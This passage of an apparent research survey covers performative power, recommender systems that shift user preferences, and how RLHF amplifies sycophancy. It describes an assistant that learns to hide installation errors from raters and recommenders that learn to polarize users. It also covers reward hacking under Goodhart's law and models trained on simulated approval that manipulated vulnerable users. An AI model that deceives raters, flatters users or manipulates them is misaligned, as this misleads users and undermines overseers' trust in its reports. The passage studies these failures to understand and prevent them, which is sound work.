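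Personalization raises P to the maximum that the surplus allows. If three creators prefer lengths of 5, 9 and 12 minutes, a common minimum length moves them most, on average, when it is 13 minutes. The second creator then adds four minutes, the third adds one and the first gives up, so the average increase is about 1.7 minutes. With a separate rule for each creator, the platform can move each of them by four minutes.

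The firm's gain can come directly out of the creators' surplus. If the firm wants only creators whose videos would naturally run at least 10 minutes, and it knows that creators will add up to four minutes to qualify, it does best to require 14 minutes. It then accepts the creators it wanted, but one whose videos would naturally run 10 minutes has to add four, which uses up their entire surplus.

If creators regard two platforms as perfect substitutes, P drops to zero for each. Creators go wherever the bar is lower, so competition pushes both bars down until the platforms just break even. If one platform then raises its bar, all its creators move to the other and behave as before. Lowering the bar would change behaviour but lose the platform money, and the result includes only actions that do not lose money.

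People are still influenced when each firm has zero power, because the creators adapt to the common bar. If the two firms colluded, they would regain the power of a monopoly. The result also leaves out the options of a firm whose investors are willing to fund losses.

### Memory, habit and repeated deployment

In this model, people change their behaviour but not their preferences. That assumption describes creators better than viewers, whose preferences a feed can change. Once a feed has given someone a taste for conspiracy theories, they will find a rival feed with fewer of them less appealing, so competition may preserve the change instead of undoing it.

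The model also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it rationally. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) analyses firms that disclose one model and deploy another. People who compare the rules such firms publish may choose the wrong platform.

Switching costs restore the power that competition removes. If a creator's cost of moving to an identical rival is 3, the surplus rises from 0 to 3 and the limit on P rises from 0 to 6 minutes. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarizes the classic economic finding that firms in markets with switching costs first invest in attracting customers and then profit from those locked in.

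*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found considerable friction in switching search engines, even though switching looks easy. In the field experiment, asking Google users to choose a search engine gained Bing only 1.1 percentage points, according to an earlier version of the paper. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing, many formed a higher opinion of it and chose to keep using it. When the researchers changed users' default to Bing, many never switched back, apparently through inattention. The researchers estimate that removing such frictions would double Bing's market share.

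The evidence is mixed on how easily people can leave a chatbot. More than four in five users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used at least two chat assistants, and the paper says switching takes negligible effort because people can open another browser tab. But people can have a second assistant without relying on it, so *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) counts the tasks people give to more than one. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that an assistant's memory of past conversations makes leaving harder, since the user would have to start again with one that doesn't know them. No measurements support this hypothesis yet, and the paper expects the effect to weaken if people can take their history with them. Some already can, because OpenAI's coding agent Codex imports session files from its rival Claude Code,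 as *Harness Engineering* (2026) documents.

Memory also makes personalization possible, which increases a monopolist's power in the market model but may help users under competition. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a user can get the full benefit of a perfectly aligned assistant from several misaligned ones if some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this result to many different users when providers can tailor their models to each of them. The weighted-average condition is plausible if two assistants favour different shops, because their biases cancel out. If every provider profits from longer conversations, they all share the same bias, and averaging doesn't remove it.

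Finally, P describes a single deployment. In the basic theory, deploying the same algorithm again doesn't change people any further, but real changes may accumulate. If each all-outrage deployment of the earlier recommender, whose P was 0.01, adds another 0.01 to the probability of clicking on outrage, the break-even horizon is 20 deployments. A test of one deployment would have shown steering to be unprofitable.

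Longer tests are harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, points out that an intervention also gives the recommender fresh data, which it can use to correct its estimates of users' tastes. If people's viewing changes afterwards, the cause may be the recommender's improved estimates.

### Measuring power in search

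P is the largest effect of any available algorithm, so the measured effect of one algorithm is a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues applied this to an older study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21 per cent increase on the second slot's click rate. P is therefore at least 0.0048.

For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged search pages at random before the user saw them. 85 volunteers used it between September 2023 and January 2024. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly 99 per cent of them on Google.

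Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its traffic. When moved down two places, it lost more than half. The first result got the most clicks in every arrangement, although Google's original first choice did better there than its replacements. On pages where Google showed a shopping box, which accounted for 3.2 per cent of clicks, a lower rank, the box and advertisements together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent.

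The researchers designed the experiment with an antitrust case in mind, in which the European Commission fined Google for favouring its own shopping service. They estimate that if a rival shopping site got 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent of those visitors came when it ranked first or second, Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic.

The volunteers were people the researchers knew or could reach, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places in the ranking. A more important limitation here is that the design treats each search as independent, so it measures how far a ranking changes the next click but cannot detect a lasting change in anyone's tastes.

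A large P can also come from good service. In an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, better recommendations increased total viewing and made users rely on recommendations more (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*). This shows that the algorithm has power over what people watch, but they may simply have found more films they liked. Hardt and colleagues likewise treat performative power as a sign of potential harm that an investigator should look into, and say that showing actual harm takes further argument.

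### Users who steer back

People can also change their behaviour to influence the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who deliberates about whether to open an item but decides on impulse how long to stay. The algorithm can show her a tempting item, which holds her longer, or one that is worth more to her. If it maximizes engagement, it shows her the tempting one unless she refuses it.

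Suppose the better item is worth 10 to her and the tempting one 8. If she always accepts, she gets 8 at every step. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and 10 at every later step. With a discount factor γ, refusing is better when 10γ > 8, so γ must exceed 0.8, which means an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of more than five steps. In general, the horizon must exceed r_b/(r_b − r_a), where r_b is the value of the better item and r_a that of the tempting one. If the tempting item is worth 9.5, her horizon must exceed 20 steps. A less patient user accepts the tempting item every time, and the algorithm achieves its objective.

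Other users affect how much patience she needs. If enough of them share her taste and are ready to refuse the tempting item, the algorithm shows the better item first and she loses nothing. A button for showing disinterest also helps, even if pressing it lowers her payoff somewhat, because she can reveal her taste without giving up the tempting item entirely. If pressing it lowers her payoff by 1 and the better item holds her attention half as long as the tempting one, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

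Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them, that their interests stay fixed during a session and that the algorithm knows their strategies. The model therefore covers conflict between users and the algorithm over what users see, but rules out the algorithm changing what they value.

Groups may need less patience than individuals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about users who add a rare signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and pair it with the label they want the algorithm to learn. If 1 per cent of users do this with a signal that otherwise appears once in 10,000 items, a firm that learns optimally from the data will give a marked item the desired label at least 99 per cent of the time. The group's gain depends on how strongly the firm's predictions affect outcomes, so it is largest on the platforms with the most power to steer people.

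## Biased and noisy feedback

An optimizer learns what it would gain by influencing people only through its feedback, which can be both biased and noisy.

### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a biased score makes a language model more sycophantic. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief, such as the idea that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Each answer either agrees with the belief (A = 1) or corrects it (A = 0), and the reward model gives each answer a score r.

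RLHF usually raises the average score while penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities of each answer. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the optimization pressure, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At β = 0 the probabilities don't change, and as β grows, they concentrate on the highest-scoring answers.

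Shapira and colleagues prove that the rate of agreement then changes by exactly

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Z is the average weight of the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have larger weights, on average, than correcting ones. If p is the share of answers that agree at the start, and M₁ and M₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the change also equals

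p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z.

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. It rises most easily when the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. A model that gives the right answer whatever the user thinks has almost no agreement to amplify.

When the pressure is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately βp(1 − p) times the *reward tilt*, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When the pressure is strong, the averages matter less than the extremes. Suppose the starting model has four possible answers to the question about muscle:

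| Answer | Starting probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brief agreement | 25% | 1 |
| Agreement with an invented explanation | 25% | 2 |
| Blunt correction | 49% | 0 |
| Friendly correction with a clear explanation | 1% | 4 |

Agreeing answers score 1.5 on average and correcting answers 0.08, so the tilt is 1.42. The model agrees half the time at first, 54 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, and 71 per cent at β = 1. Agreement then falls to 34 per cent at β = 2 and 6 per cent at β = 3, because the weight of the friendly correction grows from about 55 at β = 1 to nearly 3,000 at β = 2, which more than offsets its rarity.

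The reversal can also go the other way. If the rare, high-scoring answer charmingly endorsed the mistake and the two common high-scoring answers corrected it, agreement would fall to 29 per cent at β = 1 and then rise to 94 per cent at β = 3. A developer who tested only lightly trained versions would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers and returning the one with the highest score. For this *best-of-N* method, if no two answers tie, the change in agreement is

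N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters here, so the friendly correction would do just as well with a score of 2.1. In the example, agreement jumps to 90 per cent at N = 4, because any agreeing answer beats the blunt correction. It is still 53 per cent at N = 64 and drops to 8 per cent at N = 256, when the friendly correction nearly always turns up among the candidates.

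### How common the tilt is

Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting the user on factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others they challenge an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

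Correction scored higher on most prompts, but training can raise agreement on some questions while lowering it on others, so the average over all prompts matters less than one might expect. To test this, the researchers sorted the prompts by tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt. After reinforcement learning, that model was also more sycophantic overall.

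The measured tilt toward supportive answers may partly reflect style, such as an encouraging tone, because the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. The model wrote one set of answers under instructions to support the user and the other under instructions to put accuracy first. The reward models also had at most 7 billion parameters, whereas companies often use much larger private ones.

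Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = ln(M₁/M₀) / β

when M₁ is larger than M₀, and zero otherwise. In the four-answer example at β = 1, subtracting 0.89 from both agreeing answers brings agreement back to 50 per cent. Of all the policies that avoid an increase, this one is the closest to what RLHF would otherwise have produced, so it should sacrifice the least of whatever else the training taught. It does nothing about sycophancy that was already there.

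The penalty depends on a detector that recognizes agreement, and on knowing which beliefs are false. People often reveal a belief only through how they frame a question, and a model can endorse it by leaving out the objections. If the detector misses such answers, the penalty doesn't lower their scores, so training replaces open agreement with agreement that is harder to notice. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have not tested their penalty in training.

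### Raters who like agreement

Optimization can amplify a tilt, but the tilt has to come from the reward model, which learned from people's choices. If the reward model has unlimited data and can reproduce those choices exactly, the tilt equals the average log-odds that a rater chooses an agreeing answer over a correcting one. The log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of that choice.

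This average can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer more often than not. Suppose they choose it 60 per cent of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where it is dangerous. They choose it 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09 because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine. Weak optimization therefore reduces sycophancy.

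Early evidence of a bias came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 label them on 23 features, and used the labels to predict which answer the raters preferred. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

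Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive endorsement of the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not necessarily hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so some of their errors probably came from ignorance rather than a wish to be agreed with.

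Picking the answer this reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, made the language model less likely to repeat a user's mistakes, while reinforcement learning against the same reward model made it more likely to. The covariance theorem allows for both results, because the direction of the change depends on the starting model's answers and the optimization pressure as well as on the raters.

More recent evidence suggests that raters' bias toward agreeable answers is weak and depends on who the raters are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user in three large preference datasets. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points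 in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Many of the largest gaps appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

When users made invalid moral claims, however, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person rewards answers that share their mistake. But the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question, and the Anthropic data have the largest gap overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even appropriate agreement may do harm in training, since a reward model trained on many examples in which the user is right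 may learn to favor agreement in general.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open language models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to predict text and imitate example answers. One model, SmolLM3, sided with users' opinions 91.8 per cent of the time both before and after preference training. If p is the probability that a model agrees with the user, p(1 − p) averages at most about 0.075 for a model that agrees this often, compared with 0.25 for an undecided one, so even feedback that strongly favours agreement has little room to increase it. The largest later increase on this benchmark,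 11.7 points in another model, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

These results weaken the claim that raters made chatbots sycophantic, but raters may still be partly responsible. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the bias may have reached the small models through those answers. In all three families, the answers preferred in the preference data also activated an internal representation of sycophancy more than the rejected answers did. Yang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which may not behave like the largest ones.

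### What raters cannot see

Raters who don't favor flattery can still reward a system for misleading them if they see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A log without errors could mean that the assistant left the computer alone or that an installation failed and the assistant hid the error. If users tend to assume the former, the assistant learns to hide its errors.

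For example, suppose an installation succeeds half the time, which is worth 1 to the user, and otherwise damages the system, which is worth −3. Attempting it is worth −1 on average, so the assistant should leave the computer alone, which is worth 0. Now suppose that a user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, and so rates the outcome −0.3. If the assistant attempts the installation and hides any failure, its ratings are 1 for a success and −0.3 for a failure, an average of 0.35. If it leaves the computer alone, the log is also empty and the rating is −0.3. Training therefore favours attempting the installation and hiding failures, which is worse for the user.

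Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to raters with the one that is truly best. *Deceptive inflation* means raters overestimate the results by more, on average, than they would under the truly best policy. *Overjustification* means the system gives up some real value to stop raters from underestimating its results, for instance by displaying reassuring logs that the user has to read through. The researchers prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and the policy that looks best is not truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

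Collecting more ratings does not help, because the result holds even with unlimited data. The error would disappear if raters knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, but raters who knew that much would hardly need to observe the system. A more practical remedy is to model what raters believe when they see a given log and correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this can recover the true values completely, but that in some cases several possibilities remain that we could not tell apart even with unlimited feedback.

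This kind of influence can work over a short horizon, because the assistant changes what the user believes about a single job and the rating comes right afterwards. It can also work on people whose tastes don't shift easily, since even a careful person forms beliefs from the evidence available.

### Optimizing a flawed score too hard

A biased score can be useful up to a point. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on its judgments and optimized language models against the second model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined.

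*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49 per cent of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2 per cent of the time. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, rating the bad answer highest because of a superficial feature. Weighting each answer by e^(βr), where r is its score, raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.86 at β = 30, mainly by replacing the mediocre answer with the good one. At higher β, the bad answer increasingly replaces the good one, and quality falls to 0.78 at β = 100 and 0.55 at β = 200, even though the average score keeps rising.

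Not every flawed score produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score makes them all wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so optimization does no harm. The paper also cites work showing that, under best-of-N and similar methods, quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The four answers about muscle follow the last pattern if quality means correcting the user. Other errors mainly delay training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad answer with a middling score can stall training for a while before the model learns to favor better answers, which score higher.

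A very high score from a reward model can mean that an answer is exceptionally good or that the model is exceptionally wrong about it. High scores remain informative if extreme errors are much rarer than extreme quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimizing for the score becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

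*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that penalizing the KL divergence may not prevent this. Suppose the probability that an error exceeds X is 1/X², so that large errors are rare but not extremely rare. A model that shifts 1 per cent of its output onto answers with errors of about 10,000 raises its average score by about 100, even if those answers are no better than the rest. The shift adds only about 0.13 to the KL divergence, less than the 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers at random. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same shift would add about 500,000 to the KL divergence. The errors of the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be of the safer kind, but they warn that those of future sources of reward may not be.

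An AI system can exploit a reward model without influencing people. An answer may score well because of a quirk in the reward model that no rater shares. Such an answer neither serves nor influences anyone, and showing answers like it to raters would correct the error. But if an answer scores well because it flatters raters or hides a failure from them, they will confirm the score.

### Why noise hides slow influence

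To compare two strategies despite random errors, one can try each on a separate group of people. A common rule says that each group needs about

16 × variance / effect²

people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

The reader of political news from the second section clicks on a favoured post with probability 0.4 and on a disliked one with probability 0.1. The recommender can discover this preference from about 29 recommendations of each kind. Now suppose the disliked post also makes readers 5.2 per cent more likely to click on favoured posts over the next 29 visits, twice the break-even increase. Showing it first loses 0.3 clicks on that visit and gains 0.6 later, so influencing readers gets 0.3 more clicks than serving them. This difference is as large as the one between the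 two kinds of post, but it is harder to detect because the total number of clicks over 30 visits varies much more than a single click. The recommender needs about 1,300 readers who see the disliked post first and as many who see a favoured one, or more than 38,000 recommendations per group. That is more than a thousand times as much data as it needs to discover the preference.

Noise therefore offsets part of the benefit of a long horizon. With 300 visits, an increase of only 0.5 per cent produces the same gain of 0.3 clicks, but detecting it takes 12,800 readers per group, each followed for 300 visits. Real readers also differ in how often they click, which adds variation, and some leave before the test ends.

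Noise offers much less protection against fast influence. If raters choose flattering answers 55 per cent of the time, about 800 comparisons are enough to reveal the preference. If they also pick the wrong button at random in a fifth of cases, the bias weakens but keeps its direction. The observed rate falls to 53 per cent, and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 2,200, which is still small for a preference dataset.

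### What advertisers can measure

Advertisers try to influence people, and many cannot tell whether they have succeeded. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on online advertisements. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person and had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to return a profit of 25 per cent. Sales averaged $7 per person, but the standard deviation was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. By the rule above, an experiment needs about 735,000 people in each group to detect a 35-cent increase. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 100,000 people in each group would miss the effect 74 per cent of the time.

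Firms need more precision than that to improve their advertising. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10 per cent return from breaking even. In the published version, Lewis and Rao (2015) report that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide and that informative experiments can easily require over 10 million person-weeks.

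Ordinary records can't replace experiments. Advertisers target people who are already likely to buy, so those who see an advertisement would have bought more than other people even without it. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, this difference is 600 times as large as the advertisement's effect. A recommender that learns from its logs has a similar problem, because people who watch a lot of conspiracy videos differed from other viewers to begin with.

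Clicks are easier to study than purchases. In Lewis and Rao's data, the standard deviation of sales was about ten times the average, while for a click with probability 0.4 it is 1.2 times the average. Detecting the same percentage change therefore takes about 67 times as many people for sales as for clicks. Their figures show how noise can hide deliberate influence, but they overstate the difficulty of detecting it for a platform that counts clicks.

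### How the protection weakens

A large platform can collect more data. With 100 million users in each group, a test of a single visit can detect a rise in click probability from 0.4 to 0.4002, which is much smaller than the increase that makes influence worthwhile over 300 visits. For this reason, Lewis and Rao expect experimentation to favour very large firms.

An optimizer can also act before a difference is statistically significant. If it picks whichever of two strategies has done better so far, it will be right about 84 per cent of the time with an eighth of the data that the rule requires. This works less well when there are many strategies to try, because out of 1,000 that have no effect, about 25 will by chance look significantly better than serving people.

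Prior knowledge of psychology reduces the feedback a system needs to learn how to influence people. A recommender without it has to discover by trial and error that outrage or flattery works, whereas a language model has been trained on many descriptions of both. If that lets the model test one promising strategy instead of 1,000 arbitrary ones, it needs about a thousandth of the data, and a success is much less likely to be due to chance.

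It also helps a system to know which users it can influence. If a strategy works on only one user in 50, its average effect is 50 times smaller than if it worked on everyone, so each group in a test must be 2,500 times larger. A system that can recognize the susceptible users can test the strategy on them alone, and needs only 50 times as many people to find enough of them. Chatbots may be good at recognizing these users because people tell them so much about themselves. Language models trained on simulated approval have learned to manipulate vulnerable users while treating others normally.

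Simulated users remove most of the noise, because a developer can run the same simulated person through both strategies as often as needed. But a simulator has its own biases. If simulated users are more easily swayed than real people, training will favour influence that fails in practice, and if they are harder to sway, training will fail to reinforce influence that works.

Firms often respond to noise by choosing a less noisy measure. Advertisers count clicks because profits are too variable, and chatbot developers use ratings of single answers because the long-term effects on users are hard to measure. These substitutes need far less data, but they are biased, since people click on and praise things that do them no good later. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its 2025 GPT-4o update was sycophantic because the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

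## Simulated recommender systems

In a simulation, researchers know exactly what each user wants at every moment, which click records never show. Three research groups have used simulations to test whether standard learning algorithms discover how to influence users when doing so would earn a higher score. Each group decided in advance how recommendations would change the simulated users.

### Influence without planning

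As the first section explained, selection among myopic copies can favour those that happen to influence people. Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection, called *population-based training*, starting with two tasks simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive it could discover.

In one task, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. This guess makes the next round easier but adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, so a myopic learner should never make it.

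The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating reduces the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and increases it by 1 in the next. A learner whose discount factor γ is above 0.5 therefore does better by cooperating, while a myopic learner should always defect. Cooperation represents influence here because the learner gives up immediate reward to improve the situation it will face later.

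Ordinary myopic learners almost never made this sacrifice in either task. They often did under population-based training, especially in large populations with frequent selection, even though each copy still trained only on its current reward.

Cooperation survived even when selection happened after every round and was based only on that round's reward. A copy that switches to defecting earns 0.5 in the first round, but then earns −0.5 per round because its own earlier defection lowers its reward. The cooperating copies earn 0 per round, so selection soon overwrites the defector. Selecting on immediate reward can therefore favor copies that gave up reward earlier to get more later, because each copy still benefits from its own past actions.

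A myopic learner can go wrong even without selection. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 and hid the previous move from the learner. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner settled on cooperating most of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, its cooperative rounds usually followed other cooperative rounds, and it credited the current move with reward that the previous one had earned. This happened only from particular starting conditions, but it then lasted until the experiment ended.

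Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. The benefit of a sacrifice then goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tasks, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners, and it prevented the problem in all 30 Q-learning runs. The main exception was a population of ten with selection every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

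The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender predicts which article a reader will choose and uses its predictions to fill the top position. Readers who like the top article become more loyal and visit more often. All readers who see it become more interested in its topic, whether or not they like the article. Population-based training, with 20 learners selected for accuracy every ten steps, made the predictions become accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and typically only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps.

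Better predictions could explain part of this, because an accurate recommender shows readers the same topic more often. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at equal accuracy. The selected learners changed their readers less than ordinary learners did when accuracy was below 60 per cent, and more when it was above. This fits the idea that a learner needs a certain level of capability to exploit the incentive. The results do not separate accuracy gained by changing the readership from accuracy gained by predicting it better, so the advantage of influencing readers over serving them remains unknown.

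Context swapping did not work on the news site. It barely affected the changes in readers when the learners used population-based training, and it made learning harder when they did not. The 20 sites start with identical audiences that gradually diverge, so a learner that has adapted to one audience is repeatedly moved to others that need different recommendations. Platforms would have the same difficulty, since they cannot give every version of an algorithm an interchangeable set of users.

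The main result also appears only when the audience changes faster than individual readers' interests do. Krueger and colleagues suspect that when interests change quickly, learners must keep revising their predictions, which weakens the effect of selection. If so, readers whose interests change more easily can make influence harder to learn.

### Profile, polarize, satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their recommender a long horizon from the start. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1, as in the second section. A moderately left-wing user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.3, centrist posts with probability 0.25 and right-wing posts with probability 0.1. Two right-wing users have the mirror-image probabilities,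 and a centrist user clicks on centrist posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2.

Each recommended post from the opposing side multiplies a partisan user's probability of clicking on posts from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1. The probability cannot rise above 0.75. Centrists have no opposing side, so no recommendation changes them.

The recommender's input does not identify the user. It includes only how many posts from each source the recommender has shown and how many the user clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, whereas the more powerful versions that platforms use might have missed a form of tampering that increased reward.

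The learned policy had three phases. For a left-wing user, the recommender showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, even though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The policy also worked on four types of user that were absent from its training.

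The recommender showed centrists the posts they already preferred. The algorithm, horizon and reward were the same for them as for everyone else, and only their malleability differed. This is the study's clearest evidence that the recommender showed opposing posts because of how they affected later clicks.

The gain from tampering depends on the size of the factor, and the paper specifies only that its average is above 1. The table gives the best plan for the strongly left-wing user at several fixed values of the factor, assuming the recommender knows this user's tastes from the start. Showing only left-wing posts gets 12 clicks.

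| Increase per opposing post | Best number of opposing posts | Expected clicks | Gain over serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 12.0 | none |
| 3% | 4 | 12.1 | 1% |
| 5% | 12 | 14.1 | 18% |
| 10% | 7 | 18.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 19.9 | 66% |

Just above the break-even point, tampering is the best policy, but only by a small margin. An algorithm that converges on the best policy will adopt it anyway, so Q-learning's tampering does not show that the advantage is large.

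Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a crude comparison policy, which recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate. It earned a similar reward, and they conclude that training kept converging on tampering even though less harmful policies did about as well. But the crude policy also polarizes people by accident, because about a third of its random posts come from the side a partisan user opposes. If each such post raises the user's click probability by 10 per cent, the strongly left-wing user ends the random phase with an average click probability of about 0.56. The crude policy then gets about 13 clicks in total, assuming it settles on the right source, compared with 10 if posts had no effect on users. Its similar reward therefore does not show how well a recommender would do without polarizing users.

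### Engagement judged by earlier preferences

A 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues also measures how much influence harms the user. It represents preferences and content as directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between a user's preference and the item they choose. A perfect match scores 1, an item at a right angle scores 0, and an item in the opposite direction scores −1.

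Users start with preferences around 130 degrees and choose partly at random from what the feed offers. Their choices are less random near 80 degrees and least random near 270 degrees, where users reliably pick the best match available and so generate more engagement. This is a version of Russell's claim that predictable users are worth more, and it adds the missing explanation that predictability raises the score because users pass over fewer good items. Noise in users' choices has an unusual role here because the recommender gains partly by moving users to where their choices are less noisy.

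The rule for how simulated users' preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. The users drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current one. A recommender can therefore change their preferences by filling the feed with one kind of content.

Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender with γ = 0 and another with γ = 0.99. They scored the chosen items by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the same user would have developed with a random feed.

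| Training | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

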